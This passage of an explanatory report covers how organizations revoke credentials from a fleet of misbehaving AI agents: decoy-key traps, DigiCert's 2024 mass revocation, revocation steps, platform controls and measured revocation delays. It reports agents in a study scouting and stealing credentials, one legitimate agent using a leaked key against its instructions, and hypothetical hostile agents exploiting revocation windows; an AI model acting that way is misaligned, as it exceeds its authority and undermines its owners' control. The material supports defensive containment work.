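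In one part of the study, one legitimate agent shared the service with a swarm of attacking agents, which had roles such as scouting and collecting credentials. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the gateway could block one without affecting the others. In one run, three of the five attackers used the fake key and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving the key. The gateway denied their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept access.

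Those seconds mostly measure how long the agents took to try the key, since the gateway blocked each agent at first use. In a separate test on Google Cloud, a login to a decoy system triggered the revocation, and the first refusal came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client in that test completed all 100 of its requests.

In another swarm run, which used a different model, the legitimate agent lost access. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it fetched the debugging page and chose the key it found there. This kind of trap relies on innocent users leaving the bait alone. A human employee with a working key would have little reason to try another, but language models may be less predictable.

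Ghifiardi used small models and ran each swarm setup only once, so the results cannot show how often a commercial agent would make this mistake. They also don't show that the trap prevented theft. No agent obtained records in the run with the three revocations, but the agents had been requesting them from an address that didn't exist. A more careful comparison of 60 sessions found that attackers stole records in all 20 sessions where the debugging page leaked a real key, and in none once the leak was closed, with or without the trap. The trap identified and blocked the attacker in 19 of its 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, however, an agent ignored every decoy and used a real leaked key, so a trap that hasn't been triggered is weak evidence of safety.

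Mistaken alarms that are tolerable when they block one agent become serious if they can trigger a wider revocation. Suppose that each of the fleet's 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of innocently using a planted key. If the gateway blocks only the agent concerned, about one organization a day temporarily loses its agent. If a single alarm suspended the whole fleet, the fleet would go down on about 63% of days. Requiring alarms in five organizations on the same day would reduce false suspensions to roughly one every nine months, as long as the mistakes are independent. But an update to the shared model could make many agents start using leaked keys at once, which would set off many alarms together even though no agent had turned against its owner.

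This favors automatic suspension of single agents and human approval for anything wider. Ghifiardi similarly recommends narrow, reversible responses. But a 15-minute block is too short if the alarm comes at night and the agent regains access before anyone has looked into it. For the wholesale company's agent, the suspension could last until a person has reviewed the case. A hospital might prefer to have someone on duty who can decide within minutes.

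### DigiCert's mass revocation in July 2024

Customers and courts can delay a revocation even after people have decided on it. This happened to DigiCert, a company that issues TLS certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real website for an address. Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert must verify that the applicant controls the address. In July 2024 it found that one of its verification methods had sometimes omitted a required underscore character. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke certificates whose checks were unreliable.

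Rowley's first *DigiCert* incident report covered 83,267 certificates held by 6,807 customers. Some had probably been checked correctly, but DigiCert's records didn't show which checks had lacked the underscore, so it decided to revoke every certificate that might be affected. An agent vendor that couldn't tell which tokens a thief had copied would likewise have to revoke every token the thief might have copied.

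People disagreed about how likely the missing underscore was to cause harm. DigiCert (2024) told customers that the odds of it causing a conflict with a real address were "practically negligible." A critic replied under the incident report that some services let users create addresses within the service's own domain and rely on the underscore to stop those users from obtaining certificates they shouldn't have. If so, the danger was real. The 24-hour rule was meant to make such disputes irrelevant by requiring revocation without an estimate of the risk.

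Rowley's second *DigiCert* report (2024) covers the delay. At 22:36 UTC on July 29, DigiCert told its customers it would revoke the certificates within 24 hours. The next day Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for health benefits, asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant such an order without hearing the other side, and one did so at about 19:00 UTC, roughly an hour after the request, according to DigiCert's lawyers. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing. It covered 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand of those DigiCert planned to revoke.

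DigiCert itself delayed the rest. Within an hour of the order, it decided to allow delays until August 3 because some customers ran critical infrastructure and could not replace their certificates in time. On its status page, DigiCert (2024) invited customers with exceptional circumstances to apply for a delay. About 500 applied, and the staff could not sort the urgent cases from the others. On August 1 they stopped trying and postponed every revocation to August 3, except for customers who had finished replacing their certificates. CISA published a warning about possible disruption, *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), at 7 p.m. Eastern on July 30, which was 24 minutes after the original deadline.

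DigiCert revoked the certificates at about 19:30 UTC on August 3, almost 117 hours after its first notice. By then it had replaced Alegeus's certificates, and the court lifted the order the same day at both companies' request. Rowley's report concludes that any hint of a delay will bring a flood of requests for one. The threat of punishment had also been fairly weak. Google, which chooses the certificate issuers that its Chrome browser trusts, told DigiCert that it couldn't grant an exception but that this delay alone would not lead to sanctions.

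No one in court represented the people whom a wrongly issued certificate might deceive, so the arguments left out one side of what the threshold calculation weighs. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) quotes Alegeus's filing, which said the company had hundreds of clients and had generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice of such a change. According to *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, Alegeus claimed that revocation would hinder access to healthcare accounts, while a delay would not harm DigiCert. DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke without notice, but its lawyers say the judge did not consult them before granting the order.

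Customers who depend on an agent could make similar arguments, and might have a stronger case. A website keeps running after its certificate is revoked, even if browsers warn visitors away, but an agent without credentials can do hardly any of its work. No comparable industry rule sets a common deadline for mail providers, database suppliers and cloud companies to revoke an agent's credentials, so an issuer that acted early would have less to justify its decision to a judge than DigiCert did.

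Other differences favor acting faster. DigiCert's customers needed advance notice to install replacements, but a misbehaving agent should get neither replacement credentials nor notice. Notice also gave Alegeus time to go to court. One commenter on the DigiCert case argued that revoking first and notifying customers afterwards would have avoided the dispute. A mail provider that suspended an agent product without notice could still face a lawsuit, but the agents would already be stopped when the customer asked a court to restore access. The provider could also lift a mistaken suspension without making every customer install something new.

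Certificate issuers now have to prepare for such decisions. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* required issuers of TLS certificates to have a complete plan for mass revocation by September 1, 2025, and a CA/Browser Forum ballot (2025) proposed that they also test their plans every year.

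## Carrying out a revocation across many organizations

Nobody has a complete list of the invented fleet's 3,000 credentials, so people who decide to revoke them have to find them first. The credentials come from many issuers, and some may appear only in one customer's records or one agent's settings. DigiCert didn't have this problem, because it had a complete list of the certificates it meant to revoke and of the customers who held them.

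### The order of steps

Each organization would take roughly the following steps, while the vendor and the large issuers did their part centrally:

1. List the agent's credentials and the owner of each. Staff cannot revoke a key they don't know about, and the owner can tell them what else will stop working.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the list, because some systems stop showing a credential once someone has deleted it.
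3. Stop the issue of new credentials. Otherwise the agent, or an employee who wonders why it has stopped, can replace whatever the team revokes.
4. Invalidate refresh tokens and client secrets. A client secret is the password with which the vendor's software identifies itself to an issuer.
5. Invalidate access tokens.
6. Disable API keys and service accounts.
7. Block the remaining traffic, such as requests with self-contained tokens that services will accept until they expire.
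8. Issue new credentials, but only after removing the cause.

The order of revocation matters most for OAuth tokens. Suppose the mail provider revokes the agent's access token at 10:00 and its refresh token at 10:10. Between those times, the agent's next request fails, and its software presents the refresh token and receives a new access token that lasts until 11:00. Unless the provider also finds and revokes the new token, the agent keeps access to the mailbox for 50 minutes after its refresh token is revoked.

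API keys and service accounts don't depend on the OAuth tokens, so a second person can disable them while the first revokes the tokens. If attackers are already copying the customer database, its API key should be disabled first.

Blocking an agent's traffic is a late step because a block usually covers only part of that traffic. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) uses data from Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools in its customers' systems. Most of the connections Nudge Security found were OAuth approvals that let data pass directly between cloud services, outside the corporate network. A firewall at the wholesale company can't block that traffic. But if a company routes all its agents' requests through one gateway, staff should block the agent there immediately, before taking the other steps.

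A misbehaving agent can infer from its first failed request that something has changed, so staff who suspect an agent of misbehaving should prepare the commands for steps 3 to 7 in advance and send them close together.

### Finding the credentials

Companies that sell tools for managing agents or their access paid for most of the surveys on whether organizations know what agents they have. Alarming results help these companies sell their tools, and the respondents may not be typical.

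In September and October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in a study commissioned by Strata Identity, which sells identity software. According to the Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026), 21% said their organization kept a real-time registry or inventory of its agents. A fuller breakdown from the Alliance shows that another 32% had records that were not updated in real time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. If the fleet's 1,000 customers resembled these respondents, about 210 could look up their agent in a current registry, though the entry might not list the agent's keys.

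*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, but four in ten have yet to work out how their agents sign in.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a more dramatic figure, from a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals funded by Token Security. The title slightly overstates the finding, because the 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent during the past year and so knew about that agent when they answered. Organizations that search carefully are also more likely to discover one. Still, 41% of respondents had made such discoveries more than once, which suggests that a single search is unlikely to find every agent.

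Owners are hard to find too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey of 445 professionals for Zenity, which sells agent security software. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports a survey of 383 respondents, paid for by Oasis Security, in which more than 16% of organizations did not track when someone created a new AI identity.

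The figures most specific to OAuth are the weakest. The Hacker News published a claim by the vendor Material Security that 45% of organizations do nothing to monitor OAuth approvals at scale and 33% monitor them manually, for example with spreadsheets. Material Security's *Automating OAuth grant management* gives the sample as 45 security leaders, so the 45% is about 20 people. The company's chief executive called the survey a poll of its customers. It is also unclear whether the 33% refers to the whole sample. Material Security's *Consent is the new vulnerability* describes the manual group as a third of the half who had any governance at all, which would be seven or eight people instead of 15.

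A list of agent identities would miss many agents. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 17% of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain said they gave each agent its own identity. (Gravitee sells software for managing agents.) Nudge Security's data, which come from customers' systems instead of questionnaires, are consistent with this. Agents often use the OAuth approval or API key of the employee who created them. The median organization with any agents had seven, and more than half of these organizations had agents on at least two platforms, each with its own administration page to check.

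Staff at the wholesale company would therefore need to search the mail provider's list of approved applications, the database's list of keys, the cloud company's list of service accounts and the settings of every platform on which employees can build agents. They should also ask the agent vendor what is in its token store, which may be the best inventory available unless an intruder has altered it.

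Tool servers need a separate check. Many agents reach other software through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. South points out that such a server signs in to the final service with its own credentials, often through custom code. Those credentials can stay active after the company cuts the agent off from the server.

### Saving evidence and stopping new credentials

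On GitHub, deleted tokens and keys disappear from the settings pages, so an administrator who wants to know later what the agent could reach has to export the list of credentials before deleting them. The administrator also needs the logs to see what the agent did and which permissions it used. In a survey of 250 American and British IT leaders by JumpCloud, another identity software vendor, 36% of organizations had investigated an AI-related concern but could not tell what the AI had accessed, according to SC Media's *AI agent integration lags behind adoption, creating security gaps*.

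Logs may also be misleading in ways other than recording an agent's calls as an employee's. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that the audit log records the creation of an agent's account as the addition of an ordinary program account, so investigators have to check a separate field to see that an agent was involved.

Before the cutoff, responders usually need only to export the credential list and suspend automatic deletion of the logs. They can copy the logs afterward, because copying months of them first could take hours, during which the fleet would send millions of requests. A suspect agent must not be able to change the list or the logs.

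To stop new credentials from being issued, an administrator may have to disable whatever creates them. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an agent's account is called an agent identity and is created from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint has its own account, which Microsoft automatically allows to create up to 250 agent identities. An administrator can't withdraw this permission, so she has to disable or remove the blueprint's account. If she disables only the current agent, the software that controls the blueprint can create another.

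She may also want to stop employees from approving new agents from outside vendors. Entra has no separate setting for this, so she would have to stop them from approving any applications at all, including useful ones unrelated to AI.

### Ways to invalidate tokens

The vendor can revoke tokens using the procedure in RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt et al., 2013). Each refresh token needs its own request, so revoking the fleet's mailbox tokens would take 1,000 requests. A customer's security team can't use this procedure because it normally has neither the token nor the vendor's client secret.

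Even without having the tokens themselves, an issuer can stop renewing all of an agent product's tokens by disabling the client, which is its registration of the product. A milder measure is to replace the client secret. Software with the new secret keeps working, but a thief who has only refresh tokens and the old secret can't renew his access. This works only for clients that have to present a secret, and software on users' own computers generally can't store one securely. Like any rotation, it also doesn't stop a misbehaving agent.

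Self-contained access tokens may keep working until they expire, despite all these measures. Token introspection, a 2015 standard, avoids this by letting a service check with the issuer whether a token is still active, but both sides must have set it up before the emergency. In *Token Status List (TSL)*, Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026) propose a format for a list where an issuer publishes the status of its signed tokens and services can check it. In February 2026 the proposal was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards.

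An issuer can also replace the key it uses to sign tokens. Services check signatures against a list of public keys that the issuer publishes. Once the issuer removes the old public key and the services reload the list, they reject every token signed with the old key. At the mail provider, this would affect human employees at all its customers. Programs with valid refresh tokens would recover by fetching new access tokens, provided their refresh tokens don't depend on the old key. The agent would too, unless the provider had revoked its refresh token first.

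These methods work between an issuer and the services that accept its tokens. The Shared Signals Framework is meant to carry warnings between separate systems, including those of different companies. According to Tulshibagwale (2025) in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications*, a sender and a receiver first agree on which kinds of events to exchange, which people or accounts they concern and how to deliver them. The sender then transmits each event as a message called a security event token. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the types of event, such as a revoked session.

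Suppose the wholesale company's identity provider revokes a session and notifies the mail provider. The mail provider still has to match the event to the right account, and its own rules determine whether it ends the agent's access. Notifying the customer database about the session would not help, because the database checks only an API key.

The OpenID Foundation approved the framework and CAEP as final specifications in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025). Companies first tested their products against the final versions that October, according to *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (OpenID Foundation, 2025). *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the adopters. Tulshibagwale was then chief technology officer of SGNL, another adopter. Adoption by a company doesn't mean that all its products exchange events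 about agents.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) specifies which features products must share to work together. It covers the required settings, authorization between systems and the main uses. The profile was not yet final in autumn 2026. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), reviewers found that it needed changes, and on September 15 the working group decided to make them and then restart the review. The new reviews take 15 and 60 days and the vote another 14, so the profile could not be approved before mid-December.

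In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposed a more direct command. A security tool or identity provider would send an issuer a user's email address or another identifier, without needing any of the user's tokens. The issuer would have to revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in before issuing more. Parecki recommended invalidating the access tokens too, but didn't require it because some issuers can't. A success reply would mean only that revocation had begun. The issuer could send a CAEP event when revocation was complete, if both sides supported CAEP.

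The proposal revokes all of a user's tokens, rather than only those held by an agent. At the wholesale company, it would disconnect the sales manager's own mail programs along with the agent, and she could approve the agent again after signing back in. Cutting off the whole fleet would take a separate request for each manager. Parecki also recommends that each sender be able to revoke tokens only for users in its own organization, which limits abuse but prevents a single sender from covering all 1,000 organizations. The IETF never adopted Parecki's draft, and it expired in August 2026.

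| Method | Who must support it beforehand | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token revocation (RFC 7009) | The issuer and the client that sends the request | Standard since 2013 |
| Token introspection | The issuer and each service that accepts its tokens | Standard since 2015 |
| Disabling a client or replacing its secret | The issuer | Each issuer has its own procedure |
| Replacing a signing key | The issuer, and services that reload its public keys | Each issuer has its own procedure |
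| Token Status List | The issuer and each service | IETF draft as of February 2026 |
| Shared Signals Framework with CAEP | The sender and the receiver, with a connection between them | Final since September 2025; interoperability profile unfinished |
| Global Token Revocation | The issuer and the system that sends the request | Expired draft |

### Controls on four platforms

In August 2026, GitHub changed its bulk revocation so that an administrator can delete or block one type of credential and leave the others working, as GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* explains. Companies can also do this for a single organization within their enterprise account. If an agent vendor loses its customers' OAuth tokens, a customer could revoke all its OAuth tokens without breaking the SSH keys its employees use to sign in from their own computers.

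But a type can include tokens for many unrelated products. To stop only one vendor's agent, the administrator has to find the application and deny it access, suspend it or uninstall it. Bulk revocation also misses installation tokens, some deploy keys and the temporary tokens of GitHub's automation service. When an administrator blocks one kind of personal token from company resources, its owner can ask for the access back, and the company may not require approval.

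Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, lets an administrator revoke existing OAuth access and refresh tokens for a whole organization without contacting support. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* lists several exceptions that keep working, including personal API tokens, browser sessions, OAuth tokens without a refresh token, and "agent tokens". At Buildkite, agent tokens belong to programs that run build jobs and usually have nothing to do with AI. The revocation also doesn't cover approvals that users give after the administrator confirms the command, so an employee who sees that an AI agent has lost its connection can reconnect it immediately unless told not to.

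Microsoft Entra comes closer to letting a vendor stop a whole fleet at once. Agents sign in with credentials attached to their blueprint, and a vendor can use one blueprint to create agents for many customers. Datadog Security Labs warns that whoever controls the blueprint controls all of these agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a command that disables a blueprint in every organization that uses it. If the fleet's 1,000 agents shared a blueprint, their vendor could stop them all from signing in through Entra, but the API keys for the customer databases would still work.

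An Entra customer can disable a single agent or blueprint. To block new tokens for all its agents, it needs three policies: one for agents that use their own identity, one for agents with user accounts, and one that blocks employees from signing in to agents that act for them. A policy for agent identities alone would miss an agent working for a signed-in employee, because Entra treats the employee as the subject of the request.

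Microsoft recommends first running the policies in a mode that only reports what they would block. That is sensible before an emergency, but during one it gives the agent more time to act. The policies also require a paid license. Some older agents have only ordinary program accounts instead of agent identities, so staff have to find and disable them separately. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities, which should gradually reduce this work.

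Okta advertises "an instant kill switch" and containment across every system, but according to its support documentation, nothing triggers this switch automatically. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the associated authorization server one after another. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Disabling the authorization server will probably also interrupt any other programs that use it.

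According to Okta, deactivating only the agent's record leaves its credentials and linked applications in place. Deleting the record removes the agent from Okta but not from the platform where it was built, so the administrator then has to sign in to that platform and stop the agent there.

### Work left for people

None of these controls covers all three credentials in the wholesale company's example. Someone has to match a key in the database to the agent that uses it, ask whether other programs need it, disable it and check that requests now fail. Someone else may have to tell the sales staff not to reconnect the mailbox, and do so by phone because the agent reads their email.

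Suppose revoking each of the fleet's 2,000 API and service account keys takes 15 minutes. That is 500 hours of work in total, but only half an hour for each organization, which has two keys. It is harder to reach someone in every organization who can do it. If nobody responds at 200 organizations on the first night, their 400 keys remain active, even if the mail providers have suspended the product everywhere.

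In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents had already revoked an agent's access during an incident, but only 6% said they could do so within an hour. These are the respondents' own untested estimates. In a survey by Delinea, which sells access controls, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended (Help Net Security, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 2026). Some organizations could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the session.

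Where services offer an API for revocation, as GitHub does, a company could automate part of this work with a script that disables the agent at each service in the right order. The script needs powerful credentials of its own, which staff have to store where the agent can't read them. Staff also have to check separately that each revocation worked, since a success message may mean only that the service has accepted the request.

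### Restoring access

New credentials are safe only if the original problem is gone. An intruder who is still in the vendor's token store can copy the new tokens as soon as they arrive. If the model is at fault, the agent should stay disconnected until the vendor has replaced the model or found convincing evidence that the fault is fixed.

Even after a simple theft, staff should wait for GitHub's bulk deletion to finish before creating replacement keys. The deletion may also remove replacements created before it finishes, and staff who had already installed them in dozens of programs would have to start again.

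How much work it takes to restore an agent also depends on how the platform stopped it. In Entra, the sponsor, an employee responsible for an agent, can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again. This sensibly makes stopping an agent easier than restarting it. In Elastic's search and data software, an administrator cannot re-enable an agent tool's OAuth client after revoking it. According to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, she can create a new client and distribute its credentials to the users. A single user's revoked connection is easier to restore, since the user can approve it again.

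For the wholesale company, fresh consent means the sales manager reviews the permissions before approving the mailbox connection again. Merely asking her to sign in would confirm her identity without prompting her to reconsider what the agent may do. The company should also create a new database key and a new service account key, and give each only to this agent. If the saved logs show that the agent never sent mail, it doesn't need permission to send any.

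After a revocation, a manager with orders piling up might give the agent an administrator's key because it works everywhere and saves an afternoon of setup. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, and that was without an emergency. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents with ordinary program accounts, which are harder to recognize as agents. If staff must grant broader access temporarily, they should set an expiry date when they grant it, because they are unlikely to remember to remove it once the agent is working again.

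Attackers can also exploit a mass revocation by sending employees fake messages that ask them to reconnect their agent. Employees in 1,000 organizations would be expecting such a message, so they might approve a malicious application. A company can reduce this risk by having an administrator reconnect the agent for everyone and telling employees to ignore any message that asks them to do it themselves.

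## How quickly a revoked credential stops working

When the wholesale company's administrator deletes the agent's API key, the key disappears from her screen immediately, but some of the database supplier's servers may keep accepting it. The revocation window is the time between revoking a credential and the last request that a service accepts with it. This adds to the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. The window can last from a few seconds to several hours, depending on the credential, and an agent or a thief can keep using the credential throughout.

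### Causes of the delay

A large service runs on many servers around the world, and each must check whether credentials are valid. The servers keep their own copies of the credential records because looking them up in a single central database would slow requests, and a fault in that database would stop the whole service. When an administrator revokes a key, the service updates the central record first and the copies over the following seconds or minutes. Engineers call this eventual consistency because the copies will eventually agree, though nobody can say exactly when. Until they do, a revoked key works or fails depending on which server receives the request.

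With self-contained tokens, which the mail server accepts without contacting the issuer, the administrator can at least calculate the delay in advance. If the provider revokes a one-hour token ten minutes after issuing it, the token works for another 50 minutes.

Some services check for revocations only at intervals. If a mail server downloads a list of revoked tokens every 15 minutes, a token revoked just after a download remains usable for nearly 15 minutes. If the computer that supplies the list is itself five minutes behind, the server could accept a revoked token for up to 20 minutes, because the delays add up. A service that checks individual tokens with the issuer may also accept a revoked token for a minute or two, if it caches each answer for that long to reduce queries.

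*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) treats all of these as one problem, because every token is a copy of a permission that existed when the issuer created it. Processor designers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Several processor cores keep copies of the same memory, and when one core changes the value, the others have to stop using their old copies. The methods that keep processor memory consistent can also limit the use of revoked tokens. The comparison is weaker for security, because a thief tries to get as much as possible out of a revoked token, unlike a processor core with an old copy.

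### Aikido's tests of deleted Google keys

Aikido measured the 23-minute delay for deleted Google API keys in tests that Leon describes in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. The researchers ran ten trials over two days. In each one, they created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second with it until several minutes had passed without an accepted request. The deleted keys kept working for nearly 8 minutes in the shortest trial and nearly 23 in the longest, with a median of about 16. A few weeks later, the researchers rechecked some of the results to rule out a temporary network fault.

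The share of requests that Google accepted fell unevenly after a key was deleted. After one minute, it was still 79% in one trial but 5% in another. Even a 5% acceptance rate offers little protection, because a program can keep trying. If each request reaches a server at random, one in 20 would succeed on average, so an agent that sends two requests a second would get one through about every ten seconds.

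Acceptance also varied by location. In five further trials, the researchers sent requests at the same time from virtual machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. In the first minute of one trial, Google accepted 82% of requests from the United States, 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. Over the whole window, the median acceptance rate was 22% for the Asian machine and about 49% for the other two. Leon cannot explain the pattern from outside Google, partly because a machine in Singapore does not necessarily connect to servers in Singapore.

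This makes it hard for an administrator to check that a key has stopped working. If Google's servers still accept 5% of the requests from her location, there is about a 60% chance that ten test requests will all fail. She might then close the case while a thief on another continent is still using the key.

The true windows may be longer than the measured ones. Aikido kept its request rate low to avoid burdening Google, and Leon warns that an attacker has no reason to do so. If only one request in 1,000 still succeeds towards the end, a tester who sends four requests a second for five minutes, or 1,200 in total, has about a 30% chance of seeing them all fail and stopping too early. Ten trials from one home internet connection are a small sample of Google's worldwide traffic, so the median could be well off in either direction. Aikido sells security products and benefits from a striking result,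 but anyone with a Google account can repeat the test.

The delay depended on the type of credential. Keys for Google Maps and Google's BigQuery database service took about as long to stop working as the keys in the main trials, which could all use Gemini, Google's AI model. A newer kind of key made for Gemini stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. Leon concludes that Google could revoke its older keys faster too, since all three types operate on the same scale. That seems right, though we can't tell from the comparison how much work the change would take.

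When someone deletes a key, Google's interface displays a message that the key can no longer make requests, even though Google may still accept them for a while. The interface offers no way to speed up the process or confirm that it has finished. A traffic graph shows requests that Google accepts with the deleted key, but it groups refused requests from all of the project's deleted keys under one label. Once Google stops accepting the key, an investigator therefore can't tell whether a thief is still trying to use it. Leon recommends treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching the graph for accepted requests during that time.

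Google at first closed Aikido's report without planning a fix. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, the researchers believed Google saw the delay as a known property of its system, not a security problem. On May 22, 2026, Google reopened the report as a highest-priority bug. It is unclear whether Google has fixed the delay since then. A company that relies on the older keys can check by creating a spare key, deleting it and sending requests with it from several regions.

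### When a few seconds are enough

The delay was much shorter at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, where researchers found in December 2025 that a deleted access key kept working for about four seconds, according to Mreža's *Googlevi API ključevi ostaju aktivni i do pola sata nakon brisanja*. A person can't do much in four seconds, but a program could use the deleted key to create new credentials.

A credential that works only briefly after it is revoked can thus still give someone long-lasting access. Google's service account keys also have this weakness in principle. Four seconds after the wholesale company's administrator deletes the agent's key, a thief could still exchange it for an access token at a server that has not yet received the update. The five seconds that Aikido measured therefore apply only to the key, and the new token would work until it expires unless the administrator disabled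 the account.

### Four ways to limit unauthorized requests

How much harm an agent can do in a revocation window depends on the agent's speed as well as the window's length. A person who makes one request a second can make 60 in a minute, while a program that makes 100 a second, as Parakhin points out, makes 6,000. He compares four revocation methods by the most requests each would let through after the issuer revokes a credential. In the formulas below, *v* is the number of requests the agent makes per unit of time.

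With immediate notice, the issuer announces the revocation as soon as it happens. The agent can continue only until the message arrives, so the limit is *v* × *d*, where *d* is the network delay. If a recipient is offline, the issuer has to either wait for it or carry on without knowing whether it has stopped.

With periodic checking, the software looks up the credential's status every *c* units of time. In the worst case, the credential is revoked just after a check, so the limit is *v* × (*d* + *c*).

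With expiry, nobody sends or checks anything, and the credential works until its lifetime *T* ends, so the limit is *v* × *T*. Heartbeat credentials, which lapse unless someone keeps renewing them, use a very short *T*.

The fourth method gives each credential a fixed number of uses, *n*, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one. If the issuer revokes the credential after the agent has made *k* requests, the agent can make *n* − *k* more before it has to ask, and the issuer will then refuse. The agent can therefore make at most *n* requests after revocation, and a faster agent only reaches that limit sooner.

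Parakhin tested the formulas in a simulation. In the scenario he emphasizes most, one agent updates a customer database at a constant 100 requests per time step, and the issuer revokes the agent's credential at the start.

| Method | Most requests after revocation | Settings, in time steps or uses | Simulated unauthorized requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | *v* × *d* | *d* = 5 | 500 |
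| Periodic checking | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | *d* = 1, *c* = 23 | 2,400 |
| Expiry | *v* × *T* | *T* = 60 | 6,000 |
| Fixed number of uses | *n* | *n* = 50 | 50 |

Because nothing in this scenario is random, all ten runs of each method gave the same result, which equals the value from the formula. The simulation checks Parakhin's arithmetic and code but provides no further evidence about real systems. The ranking of the methods also follows from the settings. Periodic checking had a network delay of one step, while immediate notice had a delay of five. With a five-step delay, periodic checking would have let through 2,800 requests. If Parakhin had allowed 600 uses per credential instead of 50, immediate notice would have come out ahead.

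His other two scenarios produced different rankings. In a simulated bank, ten agents passed authority down a chain and acted only about half the time. Immediate notice let through about 15 unauthorized requests on average, expiry 30, the fixed number of uses 32 and periodic checking 35. In the third scenario, a program revoked access automatically when an agent's behavior changed. Periodic checking did best, letting through about 11 unauthorized requests, compared with 16 for the fixed number of uses, 108 for immediate notice and 2,951 for expiry.

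Parakhin stresses that limiting each token to a fixed number of uses reduced unauthorized requests 184-fold compared with expiry in that last scenario. But he had set the token lifetime to 3,000 steps in a simulation that ended after 300, so no token could expire. With a lifetime of 60 steps, the gap would have been far smaller. He also concludes, more cautiously and more plausibly, that the best method depends on the circumstances, and that a fixed number of uses caps unauthorized requests when nobody knows how fast an agent will act.

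That ceiling applies to each credential separately. An agent with three credentials, each good for 50 uses, can make 150 requests after the issuer has revoked all of them, and an agent with 20 such credentials can make 1,000. The ceiling also doesn't limit what each request can do. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could spend its remaining uses on the most harmful actions it can take. At the wholesale company, one request might export the whole customer table.

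Enforcing the limit is harder in practice than in the simulation, where each agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when it reaches *n*. A thief's software wouldn't keep count, so the service has to. A service with many servers then faces the original problem again, since each server needs a current count of the uses the others have accepted. If every server checked a shared counter before accepting a request, it could also check then whether the credential was still valid, and the limit would add little. The service could instead divide the allowance, for example by letting each of five servers accept 10 uses. An agent whose requests all went to one server would then have to renew its credential after every 10 requests instead of every 50.

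Renewals also add trips to the issuer. Parakhin estimates that 2% of requests need an extra trip when the limit is 50 uses, and 10% when it is ten. He simulated no more than ten agents at a time. He also works as a data engineer at Okta, which could profit if companies decided that ordinary tokens were too risky for agents. He has published his code, so others can rerun the simulation with their own settings.

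### Requests from the invented fleet

The hypothetical fleet has 1,000 agents that each send two requests a second. The table shows the largest number of requests that could get through after revocation if every agent uses the revoked credential for all its requests.

| Credential or method | Longest delay | Requests per agent | Requests from the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that stops working in five seconds | 5 seconds | 10 | 10,000 |
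| Credential limited to 50 uses | 25 seconds | 50 | 50,000 |
| Key that stops working in one minute | 1 minute | 120 | 120,000 |
| Token checked against a list every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| Older Google API key, longest measured window | 23 minutes | 2,760 | 2.76 million |
| Self-contained token with a one-hour lifetime | 1 hour | 7,200 | 7.2 million |
| Self-contained token with a 12-hour lifetime | 12 hours | 86,400 | 86.4 million |

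Actual numbers would usually be lower. The agents' one-hour tokens would have different ages at revocation. If those ages were evenly spread, the average token would have half an hour left, and the fleet would send 3.6 million requests instead of 7.2 million. The servers would refuse many of the requests made with older Google keys. At the 49% acceptance rate Aikido found for its American and European machines, about 1,350 of an agent's 2,760 requests would succeed.

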